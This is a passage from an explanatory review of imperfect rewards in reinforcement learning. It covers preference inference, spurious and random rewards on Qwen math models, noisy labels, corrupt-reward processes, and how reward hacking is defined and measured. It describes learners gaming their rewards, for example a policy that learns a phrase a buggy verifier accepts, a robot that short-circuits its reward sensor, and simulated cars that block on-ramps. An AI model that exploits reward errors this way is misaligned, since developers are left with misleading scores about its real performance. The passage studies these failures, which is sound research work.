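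They also argue, without proof, that a reasonable account of human preferences would be longer. It would have to specify each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, which cultures disagree about and a person may change their mind about. This argument is open to dispute, because the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might itself work by applying their real planner to their real preferences. The reasonable account would then be about as short as the absurd ones, but its length still would not distinguish R from −R.

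Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's preferences or rationality, which observation alone can't supply. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random is enough to settle the reward's sign. Employers make the same kind of assumption about most of their annotators. People seem to make normative assumptions all the time, since they judge each other's motives and often agree. The better-than-random assumption leaves many other questions open, such as whether someone who keeps missing a deadline is bad at planning or doesn't care about it.

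Asking people what they want still requires an assumption about how their answers relate to their preferences. An answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational speaker who wanted coffee would say they wanted tea.

Examining the person's reasoning may help identify their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice decides to stay in. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but both lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she stays in when her estimated chance of winning is above 50% or when it is below. But the observer must first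 know that the number in the code is her estimate of winning, and this is much harder to establish in a human brain.

### Irrational teachers

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour, provided the observer has the right model of that person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this with simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They started from the standard calculation of how valuable each action is and altered one part at a time to represent biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, random choice and an illusion of control. An observer then used Bayes' rule to infer each simulated person's reward function from their actions.

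A person's random mistakes can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose option A is worth more to them than option B, but an observer doesn't know whether the difference is 1 or 3. A rational person chooses A every time in both cases. A person who chooses according to the logistic function picks A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the observer can infer the difference from how often they pick A. Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks this noisy behaviour identifies the reward function completely, while rational behaviour carries no information about it.

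Their first experiment used small random tasks with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. After watching 30 steps, the observer learned more from irrational people than from rational ones for every kind of bias except prospect bias, provided the bias had the right strength. Optimism helped the observer most. Under prospect bias, people become less sensitive as gains and losses grow, and they weigh losses differently from gains.

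They also simulated a driver merging into traffic who has one of four possible reward functions, so there are 2 bits to learn. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead.

| Steps planned ahead | Bits learned about the driver's reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.006 |

The driver who plans 7 steps ahead merges between two cars whatever their reward function is, so the observer learns almost nothing about it. Drivers who plan fewer steps ahead also merge if they care little about speed, but leave the road to overtake if they care about it enough.

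The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed that everyone was rational apart from some random noise. The results were much worse, and in some cases the observer would have done better to keep its initial beliefs. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. An observer who assumes they considered both will conclude that they don't want the larger one.

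An approximate model was often good enough to avoid this. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. An observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better. However, learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one required a precise model of the bias.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody can check an inference about a real person's reward function against the truth. They also chose the planner themselves, so they could give the observer the correct one and avoid the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann. With real people, the planner has to come from assumptions that behaviour alone can't confirm.

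### Agents that score below zero

A similar symmetry applies to the learner. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, asked whether an agent's intelligence could be negative. They started from a measure proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight:

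$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for environment μ, and V is the total reward that agent π can expect there. The original measure allowed only rewards between 0 and 1. Alexander and Hutter also allowed punishments down to −1.

They then defined the dual of an agent, which behaves as the original would if every reward it had seen had the opposite sign. An agent that is good at finding rewards has a dual that is equally good at finding punishments. Each environment also has a dual, in which the sign of every reward is reversed. If the programming language describes every environment and its dual with programs of the same length, the dual agent's score is the negative of the original's. One way to build such a language is to begin every program with a keyword that indicates whether its rewards are reversed.

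An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must be 0. Any reward it earns by luck in one environment becomes an equal loss in that environment's dual. An agent with a score below zero is therefore doing something that blind guessing can't do. Alexander and Hutter compare it to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test. A guesser has about one chance in a million of doing that on a 20-question test, the same as the chance of getting every question right. Alexander and Hutter consider the score and its absolute value equally valid measures, the first of performance and the second of how consistently the agent can reach an extreme.

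The symmetry holds on average over all environments but not necessarily in any one of them. For example, guessing among the four replies to 17 × 6 earns 0.25 on average. A learner with correct rewards can rise to 1, which is 0.75 above guessing, but one with inverted rewards can fall only to 0, which is 0.25 below. In a task with one safe action and many disastrous ones of differing severity, the inverted learner could fall much further.

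Anyone who knew that an agent's score was negative could make the agent useful by reversing its rewards, but it may be impossible to find the sign from the agent's program. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric language in which no procedure can find the sign for every agent with a nonzero score, because such a procedure could also decide whether any given program will ever stop running, which Turing proved impossible in general. The score in that language depends mainly on one environment and its dual. The environment penalises the agent for submitting a program, then runs the program and gives a larger reward only if it stops. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether the sign is computable in some other symmetric language. In a task that always ends and has a trusted score, a developer can run the agent and see whether it does better or worse than guessing.

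## Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported results that seem to contradict the claims that a random reward carries no information about which answers are right and that an inverted reward should make a learner that trusts it worse. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded right answers.

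They tried five rewards on the same model, which scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Wrong labels | The untrained model's most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
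| Format | Any final answer in a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards that were 1 with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1% all eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, nearly every group of attempts has identical rewards and so produces no update.

Random and wrong-label rewards rarely improved models from other families. Rewarding right answers improved the OLMo2 models, but random and wrong-label rewards left their performance roughly unchanged or made it worse. Llama models did no better.

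### Why a random reward should have no effect

In the example of 17 × 6, a fair coin gives every reply an expected reward of 0.5. The baseline is also 0.5, so every reply has an average advantage of zero. In general, the coin does not depend on the answer y, so the average in the policy-gradient update splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = 0$$

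GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change this, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero and the coin flip gives every attempt the same chance of reward.

A model that is usually right collects most of its random rewards for right answers, but it also collects most of its penalties for them. If 12 of 16 attempts are right and random rewards go to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, six right answers get an advantage of +1 and six get −1. Shao and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the gains occur because most of the rewards go to right answers.

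The policy can still drift at random, so one run may improve and another decline. Only the average over many runs should stay flat.

### How clipping breaks the balance

The limit that PPO and GRPO place on each policy change can upset this average. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the model wrote 1,024 attempts at a time and then made eight updates, each on 128 of them. By the later updates, the policy differed from the one that had written the attempts. Let q be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The algorithm maximises

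$$\min\bigl(qA,\; \text{clip}(q,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\bigr)$$

where clip replaces any q outside the range with the nearest limit. A reward stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a penalty stops pushing it down once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

With a random reward, upward and downward pushes cancel as long as q stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping leaves only the penalties active, so the average push is downward, and below 0.8 it leaves only the rewards active, so the average push is upward. Clipping therefore tends to return a token's probability to its earlier value.

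Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours tokens that are already likely. Once a token's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value, only penalties still affect it. A token that starts at 0.85 can never reach that limit, which would be 1.02, while a token that starts at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024.

The argument treats each token separately, although their probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the only alternative to the likely token has a probability of 0.15, so its clipping limits are 0.12 and 0.18. If its probability falls below 0.12, clipping pushes it back up, and the likely token's probability falls by the same amount. The calculation proves that clipping can create an average push, but not how strongly that push favours likely tokens.

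Experiments partly support the idea. The average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose during training with clipping and stayed about level without it. Runs without clipping showed no meaningful improvement on average. But some of them reached high accuracy, and the steadier ones made only an eighth as many updates.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare algorithms on the same model. PPO and GRPO changed its performance considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient more closely, left it flat. In a separate problem with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE had no such bias.

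### Amplifying what the model already does

Making a model's most common answer more common can raise accuracy even when the reward provides no information. If a model gives the correct answer, 102, with probability 0.4 and each wrong answer less often, training it to always give its most common answer will make it right every time. The same change would make it always wrong if its most common answer were 96. The information that determines the outcome is already in the model before training.

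Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the total score to 59.5%, accounting for about half of the gain. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, so training that made code more common would hurt that model.

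Writing code can't be the only useful habit. When answers containing Python earned no reward, the format reward no longer produced a gain, but the wrong-label reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. Rewarding answers that avoided repetition also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models but not the others.

### Is the clipping bias large enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping does not cause the gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is, on average, at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

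The calculation limits how large the correction can be, but even a small correction could affect training. The unclipped part points in a random direction each time and averages zero, whereas the correction might point the same way each time. A consistent push one-seventeenth the size of the noise would match the random error in the average after about 300 independent attempts, and training uses far more than that.

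Their experiments are a more serious challenge, because runs without clipping often improved and runs with clipping sometimes got worse. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before the updates became too large and its performance collapsed. The same model also improved with clipping. These results conflict with the averages that Shao and colleagues reported, and random rewards make runs vary so much that a handful of seeds may be too few to resolve the conflict.

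Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowered the policy's entropy, while entropy rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so lower entropy cannot fully explain the gains.

Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts are right. A perfect verifier would give the right attempts a total reward of 3 above the group average. Random rewards would give them an average total of 0, so the expected damage is the difference, 3. With eight right attempts, the expected damage is 4, and the total from random rewards also varies more. This could explain why stronger models train more steadily, but not why they improve, because random rewards give right attempts no benefit on average in either case.

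The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Chen and colleagues replaced the usual problems with harder ones from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated and improved little, while the stronger QwQ-32B improved steadily early in training. One would expect this if random rewards reinforce a model's common answers, whether through clipping or another mechanism.

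### Remembered test problems

The model might also have seen the test problems during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a test published after the Qwen model, neither model completed any of the problems.

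A model that has memorised answers could score higher after any training that makes it recall them more reliably. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program called RandomCalculation, which generates new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing verifier would almost never give a reward. For a reply a and a right answer b, they used

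$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 102, a reply of 102 earns 1 and a reply of 96 earns 0.47.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, first with five-step problems and then with ten-step ones. The four rewards had very different effects:

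- Correct rewards produced steady improvement. The trained model's reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained one.
- Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement.
- Wrong labels taken from the model's own majority answers gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the ten-step problems.
- Inverted rewards made performance collapse quickly.

The theory of informative rewards predicts these results. They also rule out the idea that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves at every mathematical task under every reward. But they don't isolate the effect of memorisation, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. On long decimal arithmetic, the model may have no useful behaviour for training to amplify.

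*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside Qwen and attributes the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model can also start answering a question correctly for other reasons, so this choice of questions assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

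### Strength at the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose that a model's gains from random or wrong rewards depend on how good it already is at the task, measured by pass@k, whether or not it has seen the test. Besides MATH-500, they used parts of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Both models had a high pass@k on the Operation and Counterfactual parts and showed no sign of having memorised them. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

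| Test and model | Before | Correct | Random | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Operation, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Operation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Counterfactual, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| Counterfactual, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
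| Logic, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Logic, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.8 | 34.4 | 23.6 | 19.2 |

On Operation, random and wrong rewards helped both models, including the Llama model that they had made worse at mathematics. Such gains therefore do not require memorising the test. On Logic, where both models had a low pass@k, only correct rewards helped.

The Counterfactual results fit less well, because wrong labels lowered both models' scores. Part of the improvement on Operation may also come from better formatting, since a format reward alone raised the Qwen model's score there by 10 points. Strength at the task seems to make these gains possible but does not guarantee them. On MATH-500, that strength is hard to distinguish from memorisation, because a model that remembers the answers will also have a high pass@k.

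### Wrong labels that were right

Gains from wrong labels need a further explanation, because such labels favor wrong replies. If the answer key for 17 × 6 lists 96, the right reply never earns a reward, while half of the example learner's wrong replies do, so Youden's J is −0.5 for that question.

Shao and colleagues suggest two ways training on wrong labels could still help on other questions. A wrong label may be close to the right answer, so the reward reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. The reward also requires an answer that the verifier can extract and parse, so it acts partly as a format reward.

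In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of the supposedly wrong labels from *Spurious Rewards* and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

To clean the data, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. They then compared the labels with these lists, using a symbolic checker followed by GPT-5 as a judge. Finally, they checked 100 examples by hand and found no mistakes by the judge. The process removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. It may have removed some labels that were in fact wrong, but this only made the dataset smaller.

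They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. Training on the truly wrong labels gave lower accuracy than training on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of only 5.0 points on MATH-500. Training on the wrong labels did no better than training with a format reward, and did worse on some tests.

The model trained on wrong labels still solved more problems than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem. With more attempts, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points below the untrained model's, whereas training on correct labels raised the solve rate. The wrong labels thus seem to have made the model more consistent but reduced the variety of its answers. Average reward during training was also 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, which is unsurprising because the wrong labels were the model's own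 most common mistakes.

Accuracy fell less when fewer labels were wrong, by 1.5 points at 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms, including the forward correction and DAPO. All performed about as well as ordinary GRPO trained on equally noisy labels, and more than 3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels.

They found a similar effect with human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Five models scored 5 to 12 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

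"Destructive" in the paper's title therefore means worse than clean data, at least for the wrong labels in mathematics. The experiment also doesn't settle why random rewards help, because those rewards didn't depend on the faulty labels.

### A random reward and a random answer key

In another test, Zhu and Kang replaced each problem's answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. This lowered the model's accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points from its starting level, even though they stopped training early. Random answers and coin-toss rewards both carry zero bits about the right answer, but they affect a learner differently.

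When a coin toss decides the reward, each attempt gets a new toss. If the learner answers 102 to 17 × 6 ten times, it will earn a reward about five times, and no change to its policy can raise its expected reward. A random answer key assigns each question an answer that stays fixed across attempts. If the key lists 92 for 17 × 6, then 92 always earns a reward and 102 never does. The signal carries reliable information about the key, and a learner could in principle earn the full reward by memorising it.

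GRPO can also do harm before the learner has memorised anything. Suppose the key is equally likely to be any of the four replies, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average change to each preference is zero. With it, a match with an unlikely reply counts for more, because rewards vary less when few attempts match. In large groups, the average changes are:

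| Reply | Probability | Random reward | Random answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.026 |
| 96 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.009 |
| 112 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.010 |
| 92 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.026 |

The random key moves probability from common replies to rare ones, which hurts a model whose common replies are usually right. It also never rewards a fraction or an algebraic expression, so the model learns to answer with whole numbers even when the question needs another kind of answer.

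Zhu and Kang did not test either mechanism. They also used a learning rate ten times as high as the one in *Spurious Rewards*, which may have made the collapse worse.

### Control runs

A higher benchmark score shows that training made the model better suited to the benchmark. To find out whether the reward supplied information about which answers are correct, researchers have to rule out other sources of improvement.

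| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random rewards, with several seeds | Effects of the algorithm and the model's habits |
| A format reward | Learning to present an answer |
| The untrained model with several prompts | Ability that a better prompt would reveal |
| Problems written or generated after the model | Improvement without memorised answers |
| Models from other families | Dependence on one model's habits |

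The prompt can affect a model's score as much as training does. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning, and it scored 68.8% instead of 49.4% when they put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them reported starting scores well below those from standard evaluations. In quite a few cases, the starting model, when properly tested, scored higher than the trained model.

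Correct rewards appear to contribute much less than 29.1 points once controls are included. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 7.7 points higher with correct rewards than with random ones, 15.3 points higher than with the format reward, and 9.7 points higher than the untrained model with the placeholder text. These differences measure performance, not bits, and they can understate how much the model learns from correct rewards if the benchmark mostly tests abilities the model already has. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

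The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* says that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The version presented at a 2026 conference recommends testing several model families and including runs with uninformative rewards. The same caution applies to the experiments that trained Qwen models on failures alone or on randomly flipped verdicts.

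## Misspecified rewards whose errors the learner can exploit

A verifier's error rate is an average over the attempts it scores, and training changes which attempts the policy makes. If some kind of wrong attempt reliably earns a reward, the policy can learn to make more attempts of that kind. The error rate can therefore rise from almost 0% at the start of training to almost 100% by the end.

Suppose a model works out its answers to arithmetic questions 99% of the time and gets 60% of those right. The other 1% of the time, it writes only "The answer follows." The verifier always scores worked answers correctly, but a bug makes it accept this phrase every time. At the start of training, the verifier's verdicts are correct on 99% of attempts and its false-positive rate is 2.5%.

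A worked answer earns an average reward of 0.6 and the phrase earns 1, so the policy gradient shifts probability toward the phrase. The table shows how the average update changes a policy that has one preference for working out the answer and one for giving the phrase. The step size is 1, and worked answers stay 60% accurate.

| Updates so far | Attempts using the phrase | Observed reward | True reward | Correct verdicts |
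|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 99% |
| about 120 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 90% |
| about 140 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 50% |
| about 270 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1% |

The true reward falls by 0.02 in the first 100 updates and by more than 0.25 in the next 40. A developer who saw only the observed reward would think the model was improving throughout. If the false positives were random instead, the verifier would accept one in 40 wrong attempts no matter how the policy changed.

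The phrase becomes more common because it gets a higher average reward than working out the answer. If 95% of worked answers were right, the difference would be 0.05 instead of 0.4, and the phrase's share would at first grow only an eighth as fast.

### The corrupt-reward decision process

Everitt and colleagues put such errors into a general model, the corrupt-reward decision process:

$$\langle S, A, R, T, \dot R, C\rangle, \qquad \hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

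S is the set of states, A the set of actions and R the set of possible rewards, all between 0 and 1. T gives the probability of moving from one state to another after an action. Ṙ is the true reward, R̂ the observed reward and C the corruption function. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C turns every true reward in the shower into 1, but may leave rewards elsewhere unchanged.

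The earlier bound on worst-case regret is a no-free-lunch theorem for this model. If every corruption function is possible, no learner does well under all of them. For example, if the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by assuming that the designers had made some states safe, that at most q of the others were corrupt, that good states were plentiful, and that the learner could stay in any state it liked. In some of these environments, a learner that maximises observed reward still has regret per step close to the maximum. A Bayesian learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one does just as badly. It can't tell which states are corrupt, so it settles on the observed value that seems the best sign of a high true reward, and that value may come from a corrupt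 state.

Collecting more rewards from the same source doesn't correct the error. Random errors average out over repeated visits, but the robot could return to the shower a thousand times and read 1 every time, because it can observe the shower's reward only from inside it, where the sensor is broken.

### Feedback from somewhere else

Decoupled feedback removes this restriction by letting the learner get information about one state's reward while in another state. Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1 (if neither state is corrupt), 0 and 0 (if the second is corrupt), or 1 and 1 (if the first is corrupt).

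Now suppose the learner can ask about both states from either one, and each time the answers are 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. Any other pair of true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so these answers must be right. If the answers from the two states had differed, the learner couldn't have told which to believe.

Everitt and colleagues proved that, when at most q states are corrupt, a Bayesian learner's regret per step falls to zero if the learner can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the majority of observations is always right. A careful human evaluation in a laboratory could serve as the safe state. Watching an expert act is less reliable, because the expert's choice reveals only the relative value of states the expert can easily reach.

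The proof assumes that the error depends on where the learner is when it asks, not on what it asks about. This assumption fails if a person wrongly believes that the shower is clean, because they will give the same wrong answer when the learner asks from the kitchen. Adding more verifiers has the same limit. If they all miss the same errors, they amount to one source, and Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine leading language-model judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

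A learner without independent feedback can still optimise less aggressively. One way is quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the options whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, instead of taking the highest. Everitt and colleagues tested it on a small grid with several goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. A standard learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and earned a true reward of 0.01 per step. Quantilising learners averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, with wide variation because some picked the corrupt tile. The method works when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

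### When one reward can be hacked against another

A designer might hope to find a simplified reward that is safe to optimise however hard the learner tries. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. Call the simplified reward a proxy, and let V be the total reward a policy expects. The proxy and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

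$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{true}}(\pi) < V_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen alone is never worth enough for leaving it out to reverse a ranking.

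This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Under the second proxy, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, gets 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen gets 0. Their true rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. The same holds over only the policies that already score well on the proxy. For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, but language models choose their words at random and aren't limited to a finite set of policies.

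A verifier with random errors meets the strict condition whenever Youden's J is positive, because its average reward is then a rescaled version of the true reward. It therefore ranks every policy correctly, and the learner cannot exploit its errors.

Almost every other imperfect reward is hackable in this sense, which limits how much we can learn from the label. The definition counts any reversed pair of policies, including pairs that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

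### Correlation that fails under optimisation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a starting policy. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

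One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward was the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic. But cars trained on the proxy learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which let the motorway traffic move quickly while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so ordinary traffic contained no evidence that the proxy would fail.

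The correlation in the arithmetic example is 0.98 at the start, and it gives no warning either. What matters is how far the policy moves from the attempts on which someone measured the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here c is the correlation, Δ is the change in average reward since the start, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more often the new policy does things that the starting policy rarely did.

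A policy that always writes the phrase has a χ² of 99, because it writes the phrase 100 times as often as before. The formula then guarantees that the true reward falls by at most 1.22 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 1.21. If training instead raised the share of right answers from 59.4% to 80% and left the phrase at 1%, χ² would be only 0.18, and the formula would guarantee a true gain of at least 17 points.

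Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised χ² during training. The table gives the true reward in their five tests.

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
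| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy ended up worse than it started when optimised on the proxy alone, and better when the penalty was added. But these results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who could measure that reward would have less need of a proxy. The usual drift penalty for language models is weaker against rare tricks because it grows with the logarithm of the change. Moving the phrase from 1% to 100% of attempts incurs a penalty of 4.6 instead of 99.

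A reward function can also be misspecified when it rewards a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a task in which a learner waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and returns to the start. If the goal's reward is 100 and the full cycle takes 100 steps, repeating the cycle earns an average of 0.99 per step.

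If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, the learner earns 1.05 per step under that reward by completing the cycle and 5 by staying in the intermediate state. It therefore stays there, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues show that the standard way of fitting rewards to human choices can produce this mistake, because people choose things partly for what they lead to.

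### Delay, plateau and collapse

These theories show that exploitation is possible but not how often it occurs in language-model training. In *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse*, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding known errors to a perfect verifier. They used arithmetic with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always check the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for up to 500 steps, with new questions at every step and four attempts by the model at each question.

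The table shows how often the trained models gave the right answer on the first try. Each row after the first is a separate training run.

| What the verifier did wrong | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejected right answers containing a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
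| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. Training is delayed if the true reward lags behind that of the error-free run but eventually reaches a similar level. It plateaus if the true reward rises and then stalls well below that level, and it collapses if the true reward eventually falls.

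Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every attempt then earned a reward, so GRPO-style training had no differences in reward to learn from.

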